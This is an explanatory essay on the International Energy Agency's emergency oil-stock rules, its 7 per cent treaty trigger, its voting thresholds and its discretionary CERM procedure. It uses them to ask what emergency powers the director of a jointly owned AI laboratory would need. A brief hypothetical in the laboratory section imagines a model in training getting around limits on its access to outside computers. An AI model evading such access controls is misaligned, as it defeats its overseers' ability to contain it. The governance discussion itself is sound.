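# Emergency triggers in the International Energy Agency's oil stock releases, and what they imply for the powers of an AI laboratory's director

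## The International Energy Agency, its emergency oil stocks and the question for an AI laboratory

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris through which 32 countries prepare for and respond to interruptions in the oil supply. Most members must maintain emergency stocks of oil, held for a crisis by governments, public agencies or companies required to hold them. Members have released these stocks together six times since the IEA was founded in 1974, most recently in March 2026. The IEA calls such a coordinated response a collective action.

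The IEA's founding treaty, the 1974 Agreement on an International Energy Program (IEP Agreement), contains a numerical trigger. When members lose oil supplies equal to 7 per cent of their consumption, emergency measures take effect unless governments vote to stop them. Governments can also agree on a response case by case, without a threshold, and the IEA presents its six stock releases as agreements of this kind. An advanced AI laboratory owned jointly by several states would face the same choice between setting rules in advance and deciding case by case. It would have the further difficulty that its director might have to act before anyone else could.

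### The embargo of 1973 and the treaty of 1974

Until the late 1960s, if one supplier withheld oil from the importing countries, wells elsewhere, above all in the United States, could produce more. *The International Energy Agency* (Paterson and Fleming, 2021) attributes the failure of the 1956 and 1967 embargoes to this spare capacity. By 1973 rising demand had used it up.

In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, members of the Organization of Arab Petroleum Exporting Countries began to cut their production from about 20.8 million barrels a day to about 15.8 million. They also placed an embargo on the United States, the Netherlands, Denmark, Portugal, Rhodesia and South Africa. The IEA's official history of its first twenty years, published in 1994, attributes the embargo to the Arab group alone, though many accounts blame OPEC, the wider producers' organisation.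 According to the same history, the benchmark price rose from $2.59 to $11.65 a barrel by 1 January 1974. Slides from the IEA (2025) give the starting price as $2.90, but the price at least quadrupled on either figure.

The importing countries handled the shortage badly. Oil companies divided the available oil among their customers, using patchy information and making decisions that governments would normally have made. Governments had no better information and no agreed plan for sharing oil, and they were strongly tempted to look after themselves. Most of them belonged to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which could adopt a decision only if no member opposed it.

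Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, proposed a joint body of oil-consuming countries in a speech in London on 12 December 1973. Two months later, ministers from thirteen countries met in Washington, where the United States offered to share part of its own oil in an emergency. The American plan already included a sharing formula and criteria for deciding when a shortage existed, so defining the emergency in advance was part of the idea almost from the start. Negotiators spent March to November 1974 in Brussels turning the plan into a treaty. Etienne Davignon, the Belgian diplomat who chaired most of that work, wanted arrangements that could "rapidly be put into motion on the basis of efficient decision-making machinery".

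France stayed out of the negotiations, and for some months it was unclear whether it would let the new agency into the OECD. It abstained, along with Finland and Greece, when the OECD's council approved the agency on 15 November. Sixteen governments signed the IEP Agreement three days later. The IEA got the OECD's premises and legal standing without its unanimity rule, because the treaty had its own voting system, with weighted votes for each country and majority decisions on many matters.

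### The IEA's bodies

The Governing Board, made up of ministers or their delegates from every member country, makes the IEA's decisions, which bind the members under international law. The Management Committee, made up of senior government officials, examines questions before the Board does and sends it reports and proposals. The Standing Group on Emergency Questions, another committee of national officials, checks whether each country's stocks and plans for cutting consumption would work in a crisis. The secretariat, the IEA's permanent staff, collects the data, assesses disruptions and, under the treaty, formally states when a supply loss has reached a critical level. The Executive Director leads the secretariat and convenes governments when a crisis requires it.

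These roles come mostly from the treaty, whose text as amended in 2022 is published on Latvia's portal of legal acts as Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program*. Practice has changed a little since 1974. The IEA's *Structure*, an overview of the agency's bodies, omits the Management Committee, although the treaty still assigns it a step in the emergency procedure. According to the same overview, the Board meets at the level of ministers every two years and of officials at least once a quarter. That schedule suits budgets and work programmes, but an emergency requires an extra meeting.

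The Executive Director's position matters most for the comparison with an AI laboratory. The Governing Board appoints the director for four years at a time, and Fatih Birol has held the post since 2015. Under the OECD council decision that set up the IEA, the director and the staff are responsible to the agency's organs and report to them. They are also meant to be impartial and, as Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA organization reflects autonomy, member consensus* notes, do not represent their countries. The head of the IEA is therefore an international official with expertise and a public voice who works for a board of governments.

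### Ninety days of imports

The treaty first obliged each member to hold enough oil to sustain its consumption for 60 days with no net imports. It also provided for a later increase, and at its meeting of 8 and 9 November 1976 the Governing Board decided to raise the level to 90 days, according to an IEA volume of its decisions. The treaty lets a country meet part of the duty by other means, such as a proven ability to switch from oil to other fuels or to start up idle wells, but members rely mainly on oil stored in tanks. Paterson and Fleming doubt that fuel switching could replace much oil, and idle wells are expensive and are an option only for countries with oil in the ground.

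The basic formula multiplies average daily net imports over the previous calendar year by 90. The IEA makes a few adjustments, which it explains in the notes to its monthly stock figures. To see how they work, suppose a country's net imports in one year are 30 million tonnes of crude oil and 5 million tonnes of refined products, excluding fuel for international shipping and naphtha, a raw material for the chemical industry.

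- The IEA takes 4 per cent off the crude, to allow for the naphtha that refineries will make from it. That leaves 28.8 million tonnes.
- It multiplies the refined products by 1.065, to express them as the crude that a refinery would need to make them. That gives 5.325 million tonnes.
- The sum is 34.125 million tonnes a year, or about 93,500 tonnes a day. Ninety days of that comes to 8.4 million tonnes, which is the country's duty.

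Now suppose the country has 8 million tonnes of crude and 2 million tonnes of products in its tanks. The same two adjustments reduce the 10 million tonnes to 9.81 million. The IEA then deducts a further 10 per cent for oil that nobody could get out in an emergency, such as the layer at the bottom of a tank, which leaves 8.83 million tonnes. Dividing this by daily net imports gives 94 days of cover, four more than the country needs to comply.

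Net exporters have no stockholding obligation under this formula because they have no net imports to multiply by 90. The exemption also fits the purpose of the stocks, which is to supply a country when foreign oil stops arriving. A country that produces more oil than it uses can, at least in principle, supply itself. The IEA names Canada, Mexico and Norway as exempt because they are net exporters.

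Members' actual stocks vary widely. IntelliNews' *How long would countries' oil stocks last?* charts IEA figures from March 2026 that show South Korea with stocks equal to 208 days of net imports and Japan with 200. Australia had 49 and was the only member well below the required level. A country can therefore fall short of this legally binding duty and remain a member.

Before joining, a country must show that it meets the conditions in the IEA's *Membership*, which include 90 days of reserves to which the government has immediate access, a programme for cutting oil use by up to 10 per cent, and the legal means to carry out emergency measures at home. Colombia has completed the technical and policy reviews, and ministers invited it in February 2026 to become the 33rd member (IEA, 2026).

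### Who holds the oil

Countries can hold their stocks in three ways, which the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* describes country by country. Government stocks belong to the state, which usually pays for them from its budget and keeps them only for emergencies. The United States, the Czech Republic and New Zealand rely only on government stocks. The American Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the largest emergency stockpile in the world, held about 415 million barrels in late February 2026. Agency stocks belong to a separate body that holds oil on behalf of the government or the industry. Germany, Belgium, Ireland and four other members use only this method.

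Under the remaining method, a government orders importers, refiners or wholesalers to keep a minimum stock in proportion to their imports or sales. Nine members depend on these obliged industry stocks, including the United Kingdom, Australia and Switzerland. The nine also include Mexico and Norway, even though the treaty exempts them from its stockholding duty. Another twelve countries, including Japan, France and Italy, combine company stocks with government or agency stocks.

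The ninety days include oil that a refinery keeps for its ordinary business as well as oil that the law requires it to keep. A country may also count oil stored in another country if the two governments have an agreement that guarantees access in a crisis. A company or agency may count some oil that it does not own, under a contract called a ticket. A firm with more oil than it needs reserves some of it for a buyer in return for a fee, and the buyer may purchase that oil in an emergency. The seller may not count the same barrels towards its own duty.

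The IEA itself owns no oil. In March 2026 its members held over 1.2 billion barrels of emergency stocks, plus 600 million barrels of industry stocks under government obligation, according to the IEA (2026). The agency's operating budget in 2024 was 77.9 million euros, which would have bought roughly one million barrels at that year's prices. When members agree on a release, each government has to release its own stocks, or allow its agency and its companies to do so, under its own law. A member may also draw on its stocks for a purely domestic crisis, but it then informs the secretariat of the circumstances. The Executive Director can warn governments, call them together and recommend a release, but cannot release any oil.

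### A laboratory that several states own

The head of a joint AI laboratory would be in a different position, because the laboratory itself would run the computers and hold the AI systems. A joint AI laboratory is a proposed laboratory for advanced AI that several states would own and govern. None exists, but there are published designs. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed one of the most ambitious in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* in 2023. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, support the consortium collectively and share in the benefits.

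Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has argued for a more commercial model, using the example of Intelsat, the international organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to build and own a network of communications satellites. Other writers speak of a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together. These designs differ in who may join, what the laboratory may sell and whether it would have rivals. All of them would give control of a very powerful technology to an organisation backed by many governments and, presumably, run day to day by one person.

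The founders would have to settle what the director may do in an emergency. Suppose that staff discover at night that an intruder is copying the laboratory's most capable model, or that a model in training has begun to get around the limits on its access to outside computers. Cutting the network connection, stopping the training run or shutting down every copy of the model might prevent serious harm, but any of these steps might also destroy months of work, interrupt a service that member states rely on, or favour one member over another in a dispute. Waiting for a board of ministers to decide may take too long, but letting the director act alone gives one person temporary sole control over something that the founders chose to own jointly because they did not trust any one party with it.

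One answer is to let the director act alone until the board has met. The founders could limit this interim power to certain steps and let it lapse after a day or two, but it would still rest on one person's judgement of what counts as an emergency. Alternatively, the board could make that judgement beforehand by approving standing orders, which are instructions that staff must carry out when a stated condition is met. It could also commit to meeting at very short notice for everything else. Staff who disconnected a compromised machine under a standing order would be applying the board's decision, and the director would have no discretion to abuse.

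The IEA's experience seems to support this alternative. Its members wrote a threshold into a treaty, with measures that follow unless a large enough vote stops them, and they have also agreed on very large releases of oil in a crisis. One could argue that if governments can do this for oil, they can also define AI emergencies in advance, tie a response to each definition and leave the rest to a board that meets quickly. The director would then have nothing left to decide alone. This argument is reconstructed here so that its premises can be tested one at a time, and it should not be attributed to any author cited.

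If a joint AI laboratory had triggers agreed in advance and a board that could meet quickly, would its director still need unilateral emergency powers?

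## The treaty trigger: a 7 per cent loss and confirmation unless the board objects

Articles 12 to 24 of the IEP Agreement set the levels of supply loss at which members must act together, the measures they must take, and the votes needed to stop those measures. These levels form the treaty trigger, and the lowest is a 7 per cent loss. Members have changed the voting figures as countries joined, but the levels and deadlines are the same in the original 1974 text and the amended 2022 text on Likumi.lv.

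Article 12 names two measures that the trigger sets off. Under demand restraint, every member cuts its oil consumption by a set percentage. Under allocation, members that have more than their share of the remaining oil pass some of it to members that have less. Article 12 does not mention a coordinated release of stocks, although the IEA has become known for such releases. Stocks are involved only through the formula for sharing oil, which requires no oil from them when the loss is exactly 7 per cent.

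In March 2026 the Baltic States' Energy Ministers (2026) described that month's release as a "voluntary collective action". A voluntary release differs from the compulsory measures in Article 12, whatever the size of the loss behind it. Members added a more flexible procedure after the oil disruption of 1979 to 1981, according to the second volume of the IEA's official history, and they have used that kind of procedure for their releases.

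### The levels of loss

The treaty has four levels. Three of them concern "the group", which means all participating countries added together, and one concerns a single country.

| Article | Condition | What members must do | Role of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The group loses at least 7 per cent of its consumption | Cut consumption by 7 per cent and share oil | Measures go ahead unless the board stops them |
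| 14 | The group loses at least 12 per cent of its consumption | Cut consumption by 10 per cent and share oil | Measures go ahead unless the board stops them |
| 15 | Required stock draws add up to half of members' reserve commitments | Take the steps that the board chooses, and share oil | The board must vote in favour |
| 17 | One country's consumption falls by more than 7 per cent for lack of supplies | Share oil with that country | Sharing goes ahead unless the board stops it |

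Under Articles 13 and 14, every member must cut its consumption by the same percentage, even if its own imports have not fallen. A loss from any cause counts if it is large enough, whether the cause is an embargo, a war or a hurricane.

Article 17 covers a loss that falls mainly on one country, which was the aim of the 1973 embargo on the Netherlands. The group as a whole may still have plenty of oil. The article also covers a major region of a country if that region's oil market is poorly connected to the rest, so one coast of a large country could qualify even when national supply is adequate.

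Article 18 defines the base period for measuring consumption as the most recent four quarters, with a delay of one quarter for collecting the figures. If a crisis begins in May, the January to March quarter is left out, so the base period is the previous calendar year. The base period stays fixed once measures are in force. Otherwise the cuts would gradually lower the consumption figure from which members calculate further cuts.

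Averaging over a full year evens out the seasons, which makes the figure stable but somewhat insensitive to the time of year. A loss of 6 per cent of annual average consumption in a cold January may hurt more than a loss of 7 per cent in May, yet only the second reaches the trigger. The negotiators knew about this problem and instructed the Standing Group on Emergency Questions to examine growth, seasonal variation and economic cycles and report by April 1975.

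The 7 per cent is also measured against consumption, not imports. Suppose the group uses 40 million barrels a day and imports 20 million. A 7 per cent loss is then 2.8 million barrels a day, or 14 per cent of imports. If the group imported 30 million, the same loss would be only about 9 per cent of imports. The more oil members produce for themselves, the larger the share of their imports they can lose before the trigger applies.

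### How the sharing formula brings in the stocks

Article 7 sets out who gets how much oil when the group as a whole is short. It has four steps.

- **Permissible consumption** is what remains of consumption in the base period after the compulsory cut.
- **The group supply shortfall** is the group's permissible consumption minus the oil still available to it.
- **A country's drawdown obligation** is its part of that shortfall, in proportion to its part of all members' reserve commitments. A reserve commitment is a country's 90-day stockholding duty.
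- **A country's supply right** is its permissible consumption minus its drawdown obligation.

The definition of available oil in the original text begins with "all crude oil available to the group". The copy on Likumi.lv lacks that line, apparently by mistake, since the calculation makes no sense without crude oil.

Suppose again that a group uses 40 million barrels a day, and that its supplies matched its consumption before the crisis. Supplies then fall by 4 million barrels a day, or 10 per cent. This is between 7 and 12 per cent, so every member must cut its consumption by 7 per cent. The group's permissible consumption is 37.2 million barrels a day and its available supplies are 36 million, which leaves a shortfall of 1.2 million. A country with 20 per cent of all reserve commitments has a drawdown obligation of 0.24 million barrels a day.

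If that country used 8 million barrels a day in the base period, its permissible consumption is 7.44 million and its supply right is 7.2 million. If the crisis leaves it with 6.5 million barrels a day from its own production and net imports, other members owe it 0.7 million. If it is left with 7.6 million, it owes the others 0.4 million. The supply rights of all members add up to 36 million barrels a day, which is exactly the oil available.

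The amount drawn from stocks depends on the size of the loss, though not smoothly. The figures below are for the same group, in millions of barrels a day.

| Loss of supply | Loss as a share of consumption | Compulsory cut | Permissible consumption | Oil available | Needed from stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 7 per cent | 2.8 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 0 |
| 4.0 | 10 per cent | 2.8 | 37.2 | 36.0 | 1.2 |
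| 4.7 | 11.75 per cent | 2.8 | 37.2 | 35.3 | 1.9 |
| 5.0 | 12.5 per cent | 4.0 | 36.0 | 35.0 | 1.0 |
| 8.0 | 20 per cent | 4.0 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 4.0 |

At 7 per cent, the cut in consumption covers the whole loss. Stocks cover any loss beyond that until it reaches 12 per cent, when a larger cut in consumption reduces the amount needed from stocks. A loss of 5 million barrels a day, which is above the 12 per cent threshold, therefore requires less from stocks than a loss of 4.7 million. Cutting consumption before drawing on stocks suits an embargo of unknown length, in which governments would want to save their stocks. It suits a short interruption much less well, because drivers and factories bear the first part of the loss while the stocks go unused.

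The term "drawdown obligation" is slightly misleading, because a country can keep its stocks and cut its consumption further instead. The formula still deducts the obligation from what the country may claim, and the extra cuts do not change what it owes other members or what they owe it.

Conversely, Article 16 allows a country with more stocks than its commitment requires to use the excess instead of cutting consumption. South Korea held enough stocks in March 2026 to have met its whole cut this way for some time. Australia, which fell short of its commitment, would have had to reduce its consumption.

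Net exporters have no reserve commitment and therefore no drawdown obligation, but the formula still requires them to share oil. Suppose a country produces 5 million barrels a day, exports 3 million and uses 2 million. After a 7 per cent cut in consumption, its supply right is 1.86 million barrels a day. It has 2 million available, so it owes the other members the 0.14 million it saves at home.

Article 8 sets a simpler rule for a shortage in one country. That country absorbs the loss up to 7 per cent of its consumption, and the other members supply the rest in proportion to how much oil they use. If a country that uses 2 million barrels a day loses 0.3 million, it absorbs 0.14 million and the others supply 0.16 million. A member that accounts for a quarter of the others' consumption contributes 0.04 million, which it may obtain by drawing on its stocks, cutting its own consumption or any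 other means.

This oil is sold at a price that Article 10 bases on comparable commercial sales, and Article 9 requires deliveries to stay in their normal channels as far as possible. Oil companies would do most of the physical work by redirecting cargoes, so the treaty requires an industry advisory board to convene by the time the measures start.

### From the finding to the measures

The procedure begins with a finding, the secretariat's formal statement that a loss has reached one of the levels or can reasonably be expected to. The secretariat must also calculate the loss for the group and for each country, and must consult oil companies before it decides. Article 19 then sets a deadline for every step.

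1. The secretariat reports its finding to the Management Committee and informs the member countries.
2. The committee meets within 48 hours to check the data, which is day 2 at the latest.
3. The committee reports to the Governing Board within a further 48 hours, by day 4. Its report includes the views of its members on how to handle the emergency.
4. The board meets within 48 hours of receiving the report, by day 6.
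5. The board has a further 48 hours in which to object, until day 8.
6. If it does not object, members put the measures into effect within 15 days, by day 23.

These are upper limits, and the process could move several days faster if officials met on the day of the finding and the board met the day after. Eight days is quick for some thirty governments taking on binding duties, and a further fifteen days is tolerable when tankers that loaded before the crisis are still arriving. This timetable would be far too slow for an AI laboratory that discovers someone copying its model overnight, so the laboratory could use the same order of steps but would need shorter deadlines.

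The unusual part of the design is in step 5, where the measures are confirmed by default. Under Article 19, the board needs a special majority to block them, start only some of them or change the deadline. A divided board, or one that cannot finish its discussion in time, therefore agrees to the measures in practice.

The secretariat's finding may meet the conditions of several articles at once. The board must then vote on each separately, first on the 12 per cent measures, then on the 7 per cent measures and last on help for single countries. Governments that think a 10 per cent cut is excessive can therefore reject it and still leave the 7 per cent cut in place.

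Stopping the measures takes a special majority, but the board can reverse that decision at any time by an ordinary majority. If the shortage then gets worse, members need fewer votes to restore the measures than they needed to stop them.

### How many governments it takes to object

Each country has three general votes, plus consumption votes that reflect how much oil it uses. The 2022 text lists 30 countries, with 90 general votes and 100 consumption votes, or 190 combined. The United States has 45 combined votes, Japan 17, Germany 10 and France 9, while Greece, Ireland and several other small consumers have only their three general votes.

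To stop a group measure, the objectors need 68 general votes and 114 combined votes, which is 60 per cent of the combined total. Each country has three general votes, so it takes 23 countries to reach 68. If eight of the 30 countries do not object, the measures go ahead.

The condition on combined votes adds a safeguard for the large consumers. The 23 countries outside the G7 have enough general votes (69) to stop the measures but too few combined votes (86), so they could not do so against the wishes of the seven largest economies in the table. The United States could not keep them in place by itself, because the other 29 countries have 145 combined votes, enough to stop the measures. Even if Japan and Germany joined it, the remaining countries would have 118, which is still enough. The three would need a fourth country with at least 5 combined votes, such as France, Canada or Spain.

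Both figures are fixed totals, not shares of the votes cast. Under Article 19, a government that abstains or has no instructions when the 48 hours run out therefore counts in favour of the measures, whereas in most international bodies an undecided government slows down the majority.

Help for a single country is even harder to stop, since that takes 81 general votes, or 27 of the 30 countries. Consumption votes do not count, so a large consumer that would have to give up a lot of oil has no more say than Luxembourg. Any four countries can keep the help going, and the country in trouble would presumably be one of them.

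The board has adjusted these numbers as the IEA has grown. Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst inzake een Internationaal Energieprogramma*, a Dutch official notice of October 2022, reprints the decisions that admitted ten countries, from Finland and France in 1991 to Lithuania in 2021. Each newcomer received three general votes, and each time the board raised the number needed to object. With 21 countries in the table, six could block an objection to a group measure, compared with eight in 2022. For help to a single country, the number was four in both 1991 and 2022.

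The 2022 table does not include Latvia, which the IEA's ministers unanimously invited to join in 2024 (IEA, 2024). The Dutch government's treaty database lists 31 parties, including Latvia from 14 November 2024. Norway, the remaining IEA member, is not a party and takes part under a separate 1975 decision. If the board treated Latvia like the ten earlier newcomers, the table now has 93 general votes, and 24 of the 31 countries would have to object to block a group measure. Eight countries could still preserve the measure by not objecting, and four could still preserve help for a single country in the same way.

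### Where the board has to vote in favour

Confirmation by default applies only after the secretariat has made a finding under Article 19. Under Article 21, a member that believes there is an emergency can ask the secretariat for a finding. If the secretariat has not made one after 72 hours, the member can ask for a meeting of the Management Committee, which must meet within 48 hours. The committee reports within another 48 hours if any member wishes, and the board meets within 48 hours after that. This takes up to nine days, about as long as the ordinary process.

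The measures, however, start only if an ordinary majority of the board agrees that the loss has reached one of the treaty's levels. That majority requires the same 114 combined votes and half of the general votes cast.

For example, the United States, Japan, Germany and France together have 81 combined votes. The other countries have 109, five short of the 114 that either kind of majority requires. After a finding by the secretariat, the four could therefore ensure that the measures went ahead by refusing to object. With the same votes and the same oil supply, but no finding, they could block the measures by refusing to agree.

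The board must also vote in favour of any measures once stocks run low. When the required draws reach half of all reserve commitments, or can reasonably be expected to, the secretariat makes a finding under Article 20. The Management Committee then has 72 hours to meet and another 48 to propose measures. After that, the board has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to decide, by special majority. The process can take nine days, and eight countries can block any decision.

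The most serious level has no default, probably because the treaty does not fix the response. At 7 and 12 per cent, governments agreed in 1974 on exactly how much to cut. For a crisis that had used up half of the stocks, they agreed only that the board would decide on "the measures required for meeting the necessities of the situation". Measures can take effect by default only if they are already written down. An AI laboratory would face the same limit, since its board could approve in advance only the responses it could describe.

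The group would also reach this level slowly. Suppose that it imports 20 million barrels a day, so that 90 days of imports come to 1.8 billion barrels. Using half of that amount would take 750 days at a stock draw of 1.2 million barrels a day, and 225 days at 4 million. Even at the faster rate, the board would have more than seven months' warning, so it would hardly need a default.

Article 22 lets the board adopt any suitable emergency measure that the treaty does not provide for, but only by unanimity. A single vote against stops the measure. Abstentions do not count as votes, so a reluctant government can stand aside without blocking the others. This follows a general rule in Article 61 that governments can take on new obligations only by unanimity.

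### How the measures end

Under Article 23, the measures also end by default. When the secretariat finds that the loss has fallen below the relevant level, or can reasonably be expected to, the Management Committee meets within 72 hours and reports within another 48. The board meets within a further 48 hours. The measures then lapse unless a special majority votes within 48 hours to keep some or all of them. Prolonging a group measure requires the votes of 23 of the 30 countries.

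The first deadline is a day later than at the start of an emergency, so the process can take nine days instead of eight. Any member may ask the secretariat to make this finding. If the secretariat does not make it, the board can still end the measures under Article 24, but that takes a special majority, so eight countries could keep the cuts and the sharing in force against the wishes of the other 22.

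Emergency measures start and end by default, which favours the rule that governments agreed beforehand over what most of them prefer during the crisis. This also keeps the measures from becoming permanent through inattention, provided that the secretariat carries out its role. An expiry date on a laboratory director's interim power would do the same more simply.

### What is left to the secretariat's judgement

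Under Article 19, the secretariat "shall make a finding" when a loss that reaches the trigger has occurred or "can reasonably be expected to occur", so it has no choice about whether to report one. It must still judge whether that condition is met, even with a threshold as precise as 7 per cent.

The treaty does not state how far ahead the secretariat should look or how likely a loss must be before it counts as reasonably expected. If a war closes a shipping route, the loss may reach 7 per cent after a month's closure but only 2 per cent after four days, and careful analysts with the same data could disagree about which to expect. The treaty also sets no minimum duration, so it is unclear whether a loss of 8 per cent that will probably last three days should trigger a cut in consumption that members have 15 days to introduce.

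The base period fixes the level of consumption, but no article fixes the level of supply from which the secretariat should measure the fall. If supplies were unusually high just before the crisis, a comparison with the previous month gives a larger loss than a comparison with the previous year. When the loss is between 6 and 8 per cent, the choice of comparison could determine whether it reaches the 7 per cent trigger.

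This judgement is subject to several checks. The Management Committee examines the data before the board meets, and the board can vote the measures down if it disbelieves the finding. The secretariat must give the amounts for each country, which any government can compare with its own figures. It must also consult the oil companies, although it need not follow their advice.

These checks work better against a finding that comes too early than against one that comes too late. No deadline in Article 19 applies until the secretariat has reported. If it waits a week for better data, the treaty's eight days become fifteen, and a member's only remedy is to use Article 21, under which those who want the measures have to find the votes. An official who hesitates can therefore delay the measures and change which side needs a majority. The same would be true of an AI laboratory that adopted a similar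 trigger. Someone on its staff would have to declare that the condition had been met, even if the laboratory took emergency powers away from its director.

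## Why releases are decided by discretion instead

The first big oil crisis after the IEA's founding more than doubled the price of oil without reaching the treaty trigger. Governments improvised their response between 1979 and 1981. The Governing Board then adopted decisions in 1981 and 1984 that let members act together even when a supply loss is below 7 per cent, and governments have used this discretionary route for every stock release since. The treaty trigger is still in force but has never set off the measures attached to it.

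### A crisis that stayed below 7 per cent

Iran's oil exports almost stopped in December 1978, during the revolution. An IEA fact sheet puts the peak loss at 5.6 million barrels a day, compared with 4.3 million in the 1973 crisis. This is the gross loss, before counting extra oil from other producers, whereas the trigger depends on the net loss to IEA members.

In March 1979 the Governing Board saw a serious risk that supplies would fall about 2 million barrels a day short of demand. Members agreed to cut their demand by that amount, which the Board put at about 5 per cent of their consumption. On those figures, a 7 per cent loss would have been roughly 2.8 million barrels a day. According to the IEA's official history, the group's loss never approached 7 per cent, even after war between Iraq and Iran removed about 4 million barrels a day from the market in the autumn of 1980.

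The price of crude oil still rose from $13 to $32 a barrel after the Iranian interruption, according to *International Energy Agency* (1989), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The report cites an OECD estimate that higher oil prices had cost OECD members nearly $1 trillion in real income by the end of 1981.

A small shortage can raise oil prices sharply because people cannot quickly replace the cars and furnaces that burn oil, so they keep buying as the price climbs. Companies that expect the shortage to worsen also stockpile oil, which adds to demand just as supply falls. In October 1980 IEA members agreed to urge buyers not to make "abnormal purchases" on the spot market, where oil is sold in single cargoes, but spot prices still reached about $40 a barrel by December.

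The IEA's early measures were weak. The Board stated that its action of March 1979 was a political commitment and did not legally bind members. It also set the cut of 2 million barrels a day for the whole group without dividing it among countries, so no single government was accountable for a shortfall. The Board instructed two committees of national officials to meet jointly every month and monitor supply, according to the text printed in Hansard (1979), the record of the British Parliament.

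In December 1980 ministers went further. They agreed to draw on stocks as needed to balance the market, and in effect stopped insisting on the 90-day minimum. The worst was over by January 1981, but it is hard to tell how much the IEA contributed. Badger and Belgrave, whom the IEA's history quotes, thought companies would probably have run down their stocks anyway, because business was slack and high interest rates made oil expensive to store. They still gave governments some credit for encouraging the companies and for being ready to authorise the use of the 90-day stocks.

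### Sweden's request and the letter of June 1980

The group's overall shortfall stayed below 7 per cent, but some countries had larger ones. Sweden was among them, and in May 1979 it asked the Board to activate the treaty's provision for helping a single country. This was the only formal request of its kind in the IEA's first twenty years. The request had too little support on the Board to be granted, and the Board asked the secretariat to examine the case further and consult the oil companies.

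The secretariat attributed the Swedish shortage to a severe winter, a fall in Soviet deliveries for technical reasons, other technical problems and price controls. The price controls made the request awkward, because when a government holds domestic prices below the world price, companies have a reason to sell their oil elsewhere, and other members may not want to make up the shortfall. Several international companies said they would consider helping Sweden, the causes of the shortage faded, and members never had to share any oil.

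The treaty names no causes, so by its wording any loss of more than 7 per cent counts. In June 1980, at the Board's request, Executive Director Ulf Lantzke wrote to the heads of the national delegations to explain which cases the treaty was meant to cover. He included export cuts that producing countries make for economic or political reasons, and interruptions caused by war, other hostile acts or major natural disasters. He excluded strikes, ordinary market fluctuations and the industry's normal operating difficulties. He also excluded cases in which supply would probably recover soon enough to make the treaty's measures unnecessary.

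The letter settled some of what the treaty had left unclear. For example, an 8 per cent loss that will probably last three days should not lead to a finding. But the secretariat now has to judge the cause and likely length of a loss as well as its size. The Board later wrote the letter into the IEA's Emergency Management Manual, which made an official's interpretation part of the working rules for a treaty obligation.

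The percentage itself is also open to dispute. By 1994 the manual defined normal supplies as consumption in the base period. If detailed reports from companies and governments were not yet available, the secretariat reduced a forecast of members' supplies in proportion to the estimated net loss of world supply.

Suppose members normally use 40 million barrels a day, their supplies are forecast at 40 million, and world supply is 65 million. A net world loss of 4 million barrels a day is 6.2 per cent, so members' shortfall is also 6.2 per cent, below the trigger. If the secretariat estimates the world loss at 4.6 million instead, the shortfall is 7.1 per cent. If it keeps the estimate of 4 million but the forecast was only 39.5 million, the shortfall is 7.3 per cent. A difference of about half a million barrels a day in either estimate decides whether the treaty's measures are triggered.

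### The decisions of 1981 and 1984

In February 1981 a group of officials from every member country, chaired by Lantzke, began looking for a way to handle what some of them called a "mini-crisis" or "creeping crisis". The Board adopted the result on 10 December 1981 as the Decision on Preparation for Future Supply Disruptions.

Under this decision, the secretariat monitors supply, demand and stocks continuously. When a disruption occurs, the Executive Director starts consultations with governments. If the assessment points to serious economic damage, the Board must meet promptly and decide what action to take, if any. Before 1981 no rule had required it to meet over a loss below the trigger. The decision also lists the likely options:

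- discouraging abnormal purchases
- restricting consumption
- switching to other fuels
- producing more oil at home
- drawing on stocks
- correcting imbalances between countries informally

None of the options is binding, and the decision names no size of loss at which the Board should choose any of them.

Over the next three years the secretariat concluded that releasing stocks was the most promising of these options. A release adds oil to the market at once, and traders can see how much, so it can calm panic buying as well as replace lost supply. Governments have also already paid for the oil. The secretariat thought it unrealistic to decide the timing, rate and duration of a release before a crisis, but it wanted "clear and firm procedures for prompt decision".

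The Board adopted such procedures on 11 July 1984, and they became known as the Co-ordinated Emergency Response Measures (CERM). They have four steps.

1. The chairman of the Governing Board determines that there is, or soon will be, "a significant net loss of world oil supplies", after allowing for spare production capacity, and calls a meeting.
2. The Board meets promptly and assesses the cause of the disruption, its size, its probable duration, the stocks available and the likely effect on the economy.
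3. Countries that are willing to release stocks consult on the total volume, on what each could contribute and for how long. They try to reach a consensus on what each will do "by national decision".
4. The Board takes the outcome into account and decides on the overall response. Every member must help to restore the balance between supply and demand, but it may do so by cutting consumption instead of releasing stocks.

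The 1984 decision does not define a significant loss or set a volume, start date or national shares. According to GAO, it also left practical questions for further study, including how much stock oil companies need just to keep operating, which ways of holding stocks work best in a crisis, and what demand restraint would cost each country. Helga Steeg, then the Executive Director, called the agreement a "major extension" of the agency's ability to cope with disruptions, according to MEES's *IEA Executive Director Describes Oil Stock draw Agreement*.

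Jus Cogens (2005), a legal blog, correctly explains CERM as a response to the rigidity of the treaty trigger, but that rigidity had a purpose. In 1973 the OECD could not respond without a unanimous political decision, so the founders of the IEA gave the first decision to impartial staff and made it hard for governments to reverse. The IEA's history acknowledges that CERM gave up this "fail-safe" feature, because governments must again make a political decision before anything happens. It adds that all members are committed to taking part in a response and that the treaty trigger remains available for the worst cases. But the commitment to take part is a weaker safeguard than the default it replaced, because it has no effect until the Board agrees to respond.

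### Stock releases before the treaty's measures

The 1984 decision covered losses both above and below the treaty trigger, and in February 1995 the Board reaffirmed that CERM applies to disruptions of every size. The Board also adopted a policy that, if a loss reaches the treaty trigger, it will "normally first give consideration" to a step-by-step process that gives stock releases and other measures time to work before members begin sharing oil. This policy did not change the legal text of the treaty.

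Under the 1995 decision, the secretariat should also fully consider any release that the Board may agree under CERM when it reports on whether a loss reaches the threshold. Suppose that members lose 9 per cent of their supplies and a planned release would replace 3 per cent. The secretariat could then reasonably expect a remaining loss of 6 per cent and make no finding. On this reading, a large enough discretionary release prevents the treaty trigger from operating.

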